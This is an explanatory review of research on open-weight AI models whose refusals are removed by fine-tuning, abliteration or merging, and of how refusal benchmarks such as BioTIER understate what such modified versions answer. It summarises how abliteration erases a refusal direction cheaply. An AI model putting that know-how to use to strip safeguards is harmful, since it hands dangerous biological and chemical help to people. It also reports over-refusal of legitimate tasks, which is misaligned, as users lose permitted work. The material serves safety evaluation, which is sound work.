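# Modified versions of open-weight AI models in comparisons of how readily models answer harmful requests

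## What a refusal comparison measures when anyone can change the model

A refusal comparison ranks AI language models by how often they decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, explosives or fraud. Some of these models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the provider's service. Others are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, change it and share the changed copy.

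Many people alter open-weight models to refuse less, and public model-sharing sites carry these modified versions, often under the label "uncensored". Comparisons usually test the original release, which is the model as its developer published it, with its refusals intact. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that before publishing the weights, developers also typically test only the version they have trained to refuse. The model with the reassuring score may therefore not be the one that a person with bad intentions runs.

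### How a comparison works

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a recent example. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 398 ask for material that a model should withhold from general users, and the other 144 are acceptable questions included to catch models that refuse too much. The team put every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. A request blocked by the provider's service counted as a refusal. Otherwise, a jury of three smaller language models voted on whether the answer contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for. The jury reached consensus on about 96% of the answers it graded.

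Refusal rates ranged from 96.4% of the 398 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, to 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The usual measure of permissiveness is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers in part or in full. For these two models it is 3.6% and 94.4%. (Marshall and colleagues use "compliance" to mean the opposite, that a model correctly refuses.) Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%. All the open-weight models in the ranking were original releases.

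The results of a refusal comparison depend heavily on the judge. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tried five language models as judges and compared their verdicts with his own labels for 300 answers. On whether the model had complied, the worst judge agreed with him 68.3% of the time and the best 99.7%. A ranking based on the worst judge's verdicts would partly reflect that judge's mistakes.

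Some answers are also neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. In hedged compliance, a model warns or objects but still supplies the requested content. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reported a pilot that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to terrorism-related requests. Full refusals made up 57% of the answers, and hedged compliance another 15%. The BioTIER jury counts a hedged answer as an answer, which seems right, since the person asking gets the content either way. But not every benchmark defines refusal this way, and changing the definition changes the score a great deal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts with a research purpose, some involving dangerous pathogens or toxins, and graded the answers on a five-step scale. The refusal rate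 across all models was 30.2% when only declined or deflected requests counted as refusals, and 47.3% when partial and empty answers counted too.

A compliance rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. A confident wrong answer counts the same as a correct one, so Marshall and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on access to information.

### Where refusals come from

A language model learns most of what it knows in its main training run, on an enormous body of text. In refusal training, which comes afterwards, the developer trains the model further to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Sokhansanj describes two common methods. One uses human feedback to train a second model, which then guides the first; the other adjusts the model directly using data about which answers people prefer. Both methods change the model's weights, so once the developer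 publishes them, anyone able to edit the weights can alter the refusal behavior.

The provider of a closed model can add protection outside the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four kinds: keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or trying to make it unlearn that knowledge, training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and controlling who gets access, up to withdrawing the model entirely. Filters and access rules need a provider between the user and the model, but published weights can be run without one. Hadley points out that on private hardware there is no account, log or content filter, and no provider who can cut the user off.

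These outer layers account for much of what comparisons record. When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models on 2 July 2026, some weeks after the first test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%. Almost all of its refusals in the second run came from the service's own filter, which had produced none in the first. The refusal rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on biological research tasks in a benchmark called BioSecBench-Refusal and found that provider filters triggered most refusals before the agent began to reason. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post about the same benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 refused 40% of routine, legitimate tasks at the filter and 4% after reasoning.

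Weidener and colleagues interpreted refusals by Anthropic's models similarly. The same reason code appeared in 99.8% of those models' strict refusals, which looks more like a standard response from the service than a judgement about each prompt. A ranking that places Claude above GPT-oss is therefore comparing a hosted service with downloadable model weights.

An open-weight model's refusal score may also include refusals that came from a hosting service's filter. Weidener and colleagues accessed their models through commercial services, and when the content filter of Amazon's hosting service blocked an answer, they recorded a refusal. That filter doesn't apply to someone who downloads the same weights, so the score can overstate how often the model refuses even before anyone modifies it.

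### Three routes to a modified version

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data. Models learn to refuse through training, and fine-tuning can undo this. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. Dombrowski and colleagues point to earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own trade may unintentionally publish a version that refuses less often.

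Abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration") edits a model's weights, without retraining, to suppress the internal feature that its refusals depend on.

Merging combines a modified model with another model. The merged model can have the modified model's lack of refusals and the other model's strengths, and Sokhansanj warns that it can be more powerful than the modified models used to make it. People also compress and repackage models made by all three methods for home computers, which puts more copies in circulation.

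Abliteration rests on a finding that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published in June 2024 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. While a language model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and they often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction that governed refusal. When they erased that direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model,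 declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

Because refusal depended so heavily on one direction, a single edit to the weights could suppress it permanently. If refusal had been spread through the network and intertwined with the model's other functions, removing it would have meant retraining the model or damaging it. The edit needed no training and no collection of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. Scores on most of their general ability tests barely changed.

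The edit worked better on some models than on others. Arditi and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. The edited Qwen 7B answered 79.2% of them. The edited Llama-2 70B answered only 4.4% under the benchmark's default conditions, but 62.9% under conditions closer to those of a person running it privately. Arditi and colleagues also cautioned that the finding might not carry over to larger models. Hadley has since cited a demonstration on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, though he adds that abliteration at this scale is uncertain and often degrades the model.

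Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven sets of prompts, some harmful and others incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and found a distinct direction for each set. Strengthening any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Erasing the safety-related direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety sets. A modified model may therefore still refuse questions it cannot make sense of, and a tester who counts all refusals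 alike could mistake these for safety refusals.

There is also evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues in which models still internally represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppressed the refusal. On that account, refusal is a last step that can be removed fairly easily.

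### Removal is not a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. It might present the request as part of a role-play or put it in another language. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user who asks plainly still gets a refusal. Jailbreaks work on closed models as well as open ones, take some skill to write, and may stop working once the provider patches the weakness.

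A modified version carries the change in its weights, so only the person who makes it needs any skill, and anyone who downloads it can make harmful requests directly. Sokhansanj relied on this in his tests, where nearly all the prompts were direct requests. Terms in the literature are not always consistent. For example, Arditi and colleagues call their edit a "white-box jailbreak", although it changes the weights permanently.

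Adding jailbreaks can make a benchmark look more demanding, but they test only how well the original release resists clever prompts. A model could score very well and still lose its refusals after a modification that costs five dollars.

### Three questions behind one compliance rate

Whether a comparison understates what an open-weight model will do depends on whose experience the number is meant to describe, that of an ordinary user of the original release, the average user across all versions, or a determined user. GPT-oss 120B, for example, refused 47.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, so its compliance rate is 52.9%.

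Someone who uses the model as OpenAI published it gets roughly the compliance rate the benchmark recorded. Modified versions don't affect this person's results, but the recorded rate may still be too low for other reasons. In Hadley's pilot, changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged. Hadley tried each prompt once, without follow-up, and regards all his figures as lower bounds.

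The average across everyone who runs some version of the model is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of the use goes through modified versions. If a hypothetical modified version of GPT-oss answered 95% of the prompts and accounted for 2% of all use, the average compliance rate would be 53.7%, less than one percentage point above the published score. At 30% of all use, the average would be 65.5%, more than 12 points above the published score. These calculations assume that people who choose a modified version ask the same things as everyone else, which seems doubtful.

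A determined user picks whichever version answers. If the modified version answers the same invented 95% of harmful requests, the benchmark understates the share this user can get answered by 42 percentage points, even if only a handful of people ever download that version.

That gap has a ceiling, because removing refusals can only recover answers that the original release refused to give. The ceiling is 47.1 points for GPT-oss 120B and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which already answered nearly everything. The understatement can therefore be largest for the open-weight models that rank best, and a determined user may learn very little from a ranking that separates careful open-weight developers from careless ones.

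A determined user might not need a modified version. Marshall and colleagues tested how many of the 398 dangerous prompts a person could get answered by trying several models as released. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Modification lets the user choose the most capable open-weight model that somebody has managed to strip of its refusals, rather than the most permissive original release. The gain is then in the quality of the answers, which BioTIER does not yet score. Determined users of closed models have options too, chiefly jailbreaks, and BioTIER did not test those either. The gap between Claude and GPT-oss in its ranking reflects their default behaviours, and a determined user may face a larger or smaller one.

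## Tests of modified versions that the public can download

Downloading modified versions and sending them harmful requests is the most direct way to measure how far a published score understates the compliance of models the public can download. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five original releases this way. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (*Future Internet*, October 2025), he reported that the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the originals with 19.2%. Two of the 27 models in the terrorism pilot that Hadley reported were modified, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

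Quirks in scoring are unlikely to explain gaps this large. But Sokhansanj's two averages come mostly from different models, and hardly any of his requests concern biology or chemistry.

### How Sokhansanj chose the models

Sokhansanj began with a catalogue of 8,608 repositories, or published entries, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. A script kept the entries that appeared to be modified and that people could run on their own machines. It grouped them by base model, ranked the entries in each group by number of parameters, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months, and kept the top entry from each group. The 20 highest-ranked of these made up the sample.

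The ranking didn't use download counts, and the 20 versions selected differ from the catalogue in size and model family. The smallest has 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the catalogue was about 8 billion. Half of the 20 are named after Qwen, the model line of the Chinese company Alibaba, so the script must have defined a "family" quite narrowly. Only three are named after Meta's Llama, though Llama derivatives made up about half of the catalogue. The 80.0% is therefore an average for fairly large, recent versions, which may not be the ones most people download. None of the 25 models tested has more than about 71 billion parameters, so the results don't cover GPT-oss 120B or anything larger.

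Sokhansanj ran all 25 models himself on one rented machine, so no hosting service's filter added to the refusals he recorded.

### What he asked

DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. He avoided well-known sets of harmful prompts because people who make modified versions may have used them for training. He gives the total as 50, but his appendix lists 49. The percentages fit 49 better, since no whole number of answers out of 50 makes 39%.

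Of the 49 requests, 23 relate to Chinese regulations, 14 to European Union rules and 12 to neither. He classed 19 as social harms (mostly disinformation and forbidden political content), 16 as fraud, 10 as bias and only four as direct harm to people.

One request is for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which may break Chinese rules but is ordinary speech in much of the world. A model that writes the poem is scored as complying with an "unsafe" request. Part of the original models' 19.2% compliance rate, and part of the modified models' 80.0%, therefore comes from answers that would not worry a biosecurity evaluator.

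Compliance rose in every harm category, but by different amounts. It rose most in a group called harmful instructions, where the original models complied with almost no requests and the modified models with more than 75%. That group contains three requests, about illegal drugs, self-harm and fraud, so the original models' near-zero rate is based on 15 answers. Compliance rose least for bias requests. Sokhansanj suggests that people who retrain models to refuse less may not care much about making them prejudiced. The original models already complied with 30% of requests for disinformation covered by EU rules, which left less room for an increase.

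The 12 general requests most resemble those in a conventional safety benchmark, and the modified models didn't always behave as labelled when given them. The two built on DeepSeek models complied with 50% of the general requests but 80% of the EU ones. Several EU requests are rather mild, such as one about an online tutor that pressures students into buying extra features.

### The judge changed the result

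Sokhansanj sorted answers into flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, redirections to a safer task, partial compliance (vague answers that technically do what the user asked) and full compliance. Gibberish and technical errors, which counted as non-compliance, made up about 3% of the modified models' answers and none of the original models', so they barely affect the averages.

Sokhansanj used OpenAI's GPT-5, the most accurate of the judges he tried, for the grading. On the sample he had labelled himself, GPT-5 chose the same one of six categories as he did 99.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the weakest judge. No second person labelled the sample, so the figure shows how well GPT-5 applied his reading of the categories, which other people might not share.

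The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a different judge, a DeepSeek model that agreed with him on whether an answer complied in 89.0% of the sample. In the preprint, the modified models averaged 74.1% and the originals 18.8%. Both versions of the paper cover the same models, so the change of judge probably explains most of the six-point rise between them. It also changed the ranking, moving one modified model from 13th in the preprint to among the top models in the published article.

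The preprint is still online with 74.1% in its abstract, and both figures still circulate. The 80.0% figure is better to use because it comes from the peer-reviewed version and was measured with the more accurate judge. In January 2026 the journal published a two-page notice on *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which is worth checking before relying on either figure.

### Comparing each model with its own modified version

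The 80.0% and 19.2% figures don't compare the same models before and after modification, which would be the obvious way to measure its effect. The 20 modified models descend from many different bases, and the five originals might have been unusually careful or unusually careless.

Three of the five originals have modified versions of exactly the same model among the 20, and one of the three has two, which makes four matched pairs. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* lists a compliance rate for every model, so the pairs can be compared, although these rates come from the less accurate judge.

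| Original release | Original's compliance | Type of modification | Modified version's compliance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | Not specified | 59% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | Abliteration | 67% | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12% | Abliteration | 82% | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12% | Abliteration and fine-tuning | 96% | 84 |

The average difference across the pairs is 59 points. The preprint's two group averages differ by 55 points, so the mismatch between the groups doesn't seem to have produced its main result. This conclusion is tentative because there are only four pairs, three of them from the same model line.

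The range of the increases is more informative than their average. As released, DeepSeek's model complied with 41% of the requests (39% in the published article), and its modified version answered only nine more of the 49 (about 18 percentage points). If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, chance alone could shift that difference by about 20 points either way, so this pair is weak evidence that the modification had any effect. The other three differences are far too large for chance to explain.

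The two modified versions of Qwen2.5 32B complied at different rates, 82% and 96%. The second is also quantized, meaning it is stored at lower numerical precision so that it fits on ordinary hardware. Quantization evidently didn't restore the refusals. Other modified versions of the same model may refuse more or less often than the one an evaluator tests.

Only one pair comes close to comparing a modified model with its own original. A modified Llama 3.3 70B complied with 57% of the requests, and the original Llama 3.1 70B complied with 16%. These are successive releases, so the 41-point difference includes the effect of any changes Meta made between them.

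Compliance across the 20 modified models ranged from 35% to 96% in the preprint, and the most compliant model in the published article answered nearly every request. The least compliant model in the preprint refused more often than DeepSeek's unmodified model, even though people share modified versions to avoid refusals. Someone who downloads one at random may therefore still get many refusals. A determined user can try several, so the rates for the most compliant models are a better guide to what that user could obtain than the 80.0% average.

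### Does size matter?

Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between a modified model's size and its compliance. Some versions with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion. If that holds generally, a person with a good home computer can run a model that refuses as rarely as one that needs a data centre.

In a rough check using the preprint's rates for the 20 modified models, larger models complied somewhat less often. The correlation between compliance and parameter count is about −0.4, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This is entirely due to the two largest models, both Llama derivatives that still refused many requests. Without them, the correlation is practically zero.

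The twenty models can't settle the question because they have different bases and were modified by different people in different ways. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the pair of Qwen2.5 models that the same account abliterated. The larger one complied more, 82% against 67%, but its original had also complied more than the smaller one's original. The finding is only about willingness to answer, and the larger model's answers may still be much better.

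### The terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that Hadley directs, ran the pilot and announced the results on 1 July 2026 in a press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed. The team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (151 in the press release) and tested 26 of them, in English only.

Two of the 27 were modified models, made and posted on mainstream sites by third parties, that the team included as a worst case. The two models' compliance rates, 89% and 100%, are above Sokhansanj's average but close to the top of his range, roughly as expected if the team picked models with a reputation for answering everything.

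Those rates come from small samples. If the nearly 2,500 answers were spread evenly, each model gave about 92, or between three and four for each kind of misuse. That is enough to show that a model hardly ever refuses, but not enough to compare two models on one type of weapon.

The team rightly also tested the standard counterparts of the two modified models. But Tech Against Terrorism's release gives no separate rates for those counterparts, so readers can't tell how much of the 89% and 100% came from the modification. If one of the originals already complied with 60% of the requests, for example, the modification would account for less than half of the modified model's rate.

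### When a warning comes with the answer

Hedged compliance was the pilot's largest category after full refusal, at 15% of answers. Under Tech Against Terrorism's definition, hedged answers open with a refusal, so a judge that looks mainly at the opening of an answer would count them as refusals. That would raise the pilot's refusal rate from 57% to 72%, and the judge would miss more than a third of the answers that were not full refusals. Sokhansanj's categories avoid this if the judge applies them properly, because an explained refusal must contain no substantive answer and a warning followed by the requested content counts as compliance.

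The choice of how to count hedged answers affects original releases and modified versions differently. Suppose an original has the pilot's overall split and its modified version complies with 95% of requests. If hedged answers count as compliance, the original's rate is 43% and modification adds 52 points. If they count as refusals, the original's rate is 28% and modification adds 67 points. The second figure includes 15 points for requests that the original already answered with a warning.

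### Two modified models in one average

The pilot's overall figures pool the two modified models with the other 25. The overall compliance rate is 43% if every answer short of a full refusal counts as compliance. If each model contributed the same number of answers, the other 25 averaged about 39%, and the two modified models raised the overall rate by roughly four points.

A four-point distortion is modest, but its size depends on how many modified models the team included. If the team had tested ten modified models and 17 others, and each group had answered harmful requests at the same rate as before, the overall rate would be nearly 60%. A headline average for "leading AI models" could rise by 17 points without any developer releasing a worse model. Sokhansanj reports the two groups separately, which is better, and giving each modified version its own line beside its original would be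 better still.

Pooling modified models with models as released also complicates the pilot's ranking. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, because Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest alongside Anthropic's Claude. That is a fair reading of the models as released, but the two modified models ranked near the bottom, and only open-weight models can have modified versions that the public can download.

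### Did the answers add anything to a web search?

Compliance rates count a paragraph copied from an encyclopedia the same as a detailed plan that nobody could easily find. They therefore can't be used to answer a common objection to tests like these, that the information was already on the internet.

The pilot team tried to measure how much usable help the model's answers gave beyond a web search, which it calls uplift. For each request, it had an AI agent run equivalent searches and gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Graders then compared the model's answer with that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also had to consider accuracy. Tech Against Terrorism reported that around a third of all answers provided uplift. Since 43% of answers were not full refusals, roughly 10% of all answers apparently gave some response but added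 little or nothing to a search.

Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on. Only two of the 27 were modified, so at least 13 of the 15, and at least seven of the nine, still had their safety training.

The baseline is a good idea, but its results depend on how well the agent searches. A hurried or clumsy search misses material that a patient person would find, which makes the model's answer look more helpful than it is. If the agent runs on a model that refuses some requests, it may also decline to look for the most sensitive material. Comparing one text with another also doesn't show whether a person could do more with the model's help.

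Hadley replies that the objection assumes a single decisive disclosure. A model might instead help someone a little at a time, by correcting a mistake or encouraging them to continue, and this could add up over a long conversation. That seems plausible, especially for an isolated person who is radicalising online, but the pilot can't test it because every exchange ended after one answer.

### Biological and chemical requests

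None of Sokhansanj's 49 requests is for help with a biological agent. One concerns chemistry, but it is about an illegal drug, and the few that touch on vaccines or the origin of COVID-19 test for disinformation. His finding that modified versions comply far more often may well extend to biological weapons, since abliteration acts on refusal broadly. But developers may train models more heavily to refuse requests about biology than requests for fake product reviews, and his data can't show whether the biology refusals are harder to remove.

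According to Tech Against Terrorism, the models in the pilot refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, which most models were already willing to answer in some form. Removing refusals could therefore raise compliance by up to about 80 percentage points on explosives but only about 33 on improvised chemical weapons. For the chemical requests, results from the original releases may understate the compliance of modified versions by much less than Sokhansanj's averages would suggest.

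The press release has no separate figure for biology. The count of 15 models groups biological weapons with explosives, so a model could be counted for one answer about a bomb. The release also doesn't separate the uplift results of the two modified models from those of the rest, so readers can't tell whether the modified models gave better answers or just more of them.

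## Controlled before-and-after experiments on biology and chemistry

Sokhansanj's requests included almost nothing on biology or chemical weapons, and most of his modified models had no matching original in the sample. In a July 2025 experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, put the same biological and chemical requests to a set of models before and after removing their refusals. Meta's original release of Llama 3.3 70B complied with 18% of the biological requests, and the abliterated version complied with 99%.

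The team tested eleven models from 2024. Six were from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The team removed refusals by abliteration and, separately, by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. It also fine-tuned each model on harmless material to see whether this would accidentally weaken refusals.

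### How to calculate a safety gap

Ideally, an evaluator would give a model realistic dangerous requests and compare its answers with ones written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that does this, and publishing one could help an attacker. They instead measured models' willingness to answer and their knowledge separately.

Willingness is the compliance rate, as judged by a language model, on 283 requests about biological weapons and 312 about chemical weapons. (Another 516 requests cover cyberattacks.) Knowledge is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover background knowledge that would help someone make such a weapon, but they are harmless enough to publish.

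Two formulas combine the measurements:

- effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy
- safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability of the original release

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on biology was 82% both before and after abliteration. The original release complied with 18% of requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.15. Abliteration raised compliance to 99% and effective dangerous capability to 0.99 × 0.82, or about 0.81. The safety gap is the difference, 0.66. On chemistry, the model's accuracy was 65% and its compliance rose from 21% to 99%, giving a gap of 0.51.

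Abliteration never changed a model's accuracy on either subject by more than two percentage points. Refusal training had evidently left the models' knowledge intact, so the safety gap is roughly a model's accuracy multiplied by the rise in its compliance.

### Reading knowledge past a refusal

An ordinary multiple-choice test marks a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses questions can score lower than its knowledge would allow. Removing the refusals would then raise the score and appear to add knowledge that the model already had.

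Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this by scoring the probabilities a model computes instead of the text it writes. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The team compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the answer and counted the most probable letter as the model's choice. If a model gives 90% to the opening of a refusal, 6% to B and less than 2% to each of the other letters, the test records B, even though the model would refuse if left to answer freely.

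The precaution makes little difference on WMDP, because its questions seldom provoke refusals. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, compared several open-weight models on WMDP. GPT-oss 120B refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other models refused none. The precaution matters more on harder tests. Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, refused 4.9% of the questions on an advanced biology test, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's accuracy was 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong answers and 39.8% with refusals excluded.

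Reading the first letter may understate what recent models can work out, because many of them reason through a problem in writing before they answer and this method gives them no chance to do so.

### What happened at each size

The table shows results after abliteration for eight models and after fine-tuning on harmful examples for the other two, Llama 405B and Qwen 0.5B. Dombrowski and colleagues could not abliterate Llama 405B to a good standard, and the method failed on Qwen 0.5B. The capabilities and gaps are calculated from the rounded rates in their appendix.

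| Model | Biology compliance, before → after | Biology accuracy, before → after | Biology capability after removal | Biology gap | Chemistry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% → 67% | 57% → 56% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% → 85% | 66% → 66% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 98% | 73% → 74% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% → 99% | 82% → 82% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
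| Llama 3.1 405B (fine-tuned) | 3% → 80% | 85% → 85% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (fine-tuned) | 74% → 51% | 51% → 45% | 0.23 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% → 92% | 67% → 65% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% → 99% | 75% → 74% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% → 100% | 81% → 81% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% → 98% | 84% → 84% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Every abliterated model with at least 7 billion parameters complied with 98% or more of the biological requests. The original Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate rounds to zero, so readers could not have predicted this result from its score alone.

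Chemistry gaps are smaller mainly because the models have less knowledge of chemistry, at least by this test. The original releases refused chemical requests about as often as biological ones, and most refused enough of them for modification to make a difference. The terrorism pilot had suggested that modification might add little on improvised chemical weapons, since most of its models already answered those requests in some form, but it tested newer models and used different requests.

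The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because it already complied with about three-quarters of the requests. Fine-tuning made it less compliant and less accurate. A determined user would use the original instead, so for that user the gap is zero.

Fine-tuning on harmless material also removed refusals. After training on 1,000 safe answers, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of biological requests and 89% of chemical ones. After training on the small harmful set, the same model complied less often, at 73% and 75%. The result is even more surprising because many of the harmless examples were themselves refusals. A version weakened by accident like this would have no "uncensored" label to alert an evaluator.

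### Why the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This is partly because larger models know more, so removing their refusals releases more knowledge. Suppose that the smallest and largest Llama both complied with 5% of biological requests before modification and 95% after it. The small model, with 57% accuracy, would have a gap of 0.51, while the large one, with 85% accuracy, would have a gap of 0.77.

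The measured gaps are less orderly. On biology, the gap for the abliterated Llama models is largest at 8 billion parameters. It is smaller at 70 billion because the original 70-billion-parameter model refused less. Comparing Llama 3.3 70B with an older release of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B, shows this effect clearly. Before abliteration, Llama 3.1 complied with 39% of biological requests and Llama 3.3 with 18%. After abliteration, the two are almost equally capable, at 0.82 for Llama 3.1 and 0.81 for Llama 3.3, but Llama 3.1 has a smaller gap (0.50 compared with 0.66) because its original refused less.

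In the Qwen family, the biology gap between the modified and original versions grows by 0.55 from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. More than half of that growth comes from a 0.33 drop in the original's capability, because the larger original refuses far more. The rest comes from a 0.22 rise in the modified version's capability.

A large safety gap can mean that the modified version is very capable or that the original reliably refuses harmful requests, and the two have different policy implications. Capability after refusals are removed is the better measure of what a determined user could obtain, while the gap shows how much a test of the original release would understate it. Among the abliterated models, this capability rises with size at every step in both families. Llama 405B looks like an exception in the table only because it was fine-tuned, which removed refusals less completely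 than abliteration did. It reached 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. Capability doesn't always rise with size after fine-tuning, though. After training on 1,000 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.63 and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.53.

### Does it make sense to multiply two averages?

Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy gives the share of dangerous requests it answers correctly only if the two are unrelated across questions, and they may well be related. Suppose a model complies with half of all requests and could correctly answer half. The product is 0.25, but the true share is zero if the model refuses exactly the questions it could answer, and 0.5 if it refuses exactly those it couldn't.

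This objection is weaker than it seems because abliterated models comply with nearly everything. If a model complies with 99% of requests and knows 82% of the answers, it must answer between 81% and 82% correctly, however the two overlap. The original Llama 3.3 70B complied with 18% of requests, so it could answer between 0% and 18% correctly. The gap for that model is therefore between 0.63 and 0.82, and the published formula gives a value near the bottom of that range. Independence matters much only for models that still refuse many requests after modification. The abliterated Llama 1B complied with 67% of requests and had 56% accuracy, so the share it would both comply with and answer correctly could be anywhere from 23% to 56%.

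Those ranges depend on a much bigger assumption, that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as WMDP questions. The two measurements come from different questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates the danger if models are less accurate on the dangerous ones. FAR.AI's post *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes a version of the biology test that linked the two more closely by taking WMDP questions that a safety classifier had flagged as dangerous and rewording them as open-ended requests. However, those questions are tame enough to publish, so a model may refuse them less readily than it would refuse an actual request for help with a weapon.

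### Multiple choice flatters small models

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25.

Correcting for guessing makes the effect of size look larger. On chemistry, the abliterated Llama 1B has a capability of 0.24 and the abliterated Llama 3.3 70B has 0.64, between two and three times as much. Rescaling accuracy so that 0 is pure guessing and 1 is a perfect score changes the small model's accuracy from 40% to 0.20 and the large model's from 65% to 0.53. Their capabilities are then 0.12 and 0.53, a ratio of more than four.

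Models can also guess better than chance by using cues in the answer options. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, so always picking it would score well above chance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, tested three models on the answer options without the questions. All three chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, almost a third. If Llama 3.1 8B also got those 405 right, its 74% accuracy after abliteration would correspond to about 62% on the remaining 868.

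These flaws affect both the original and its modified version, so the comparison between them still holds. However, 0.81 does not mean that a model can answer 81% of real requests correctly.

### Knowing the answer and helping a novice

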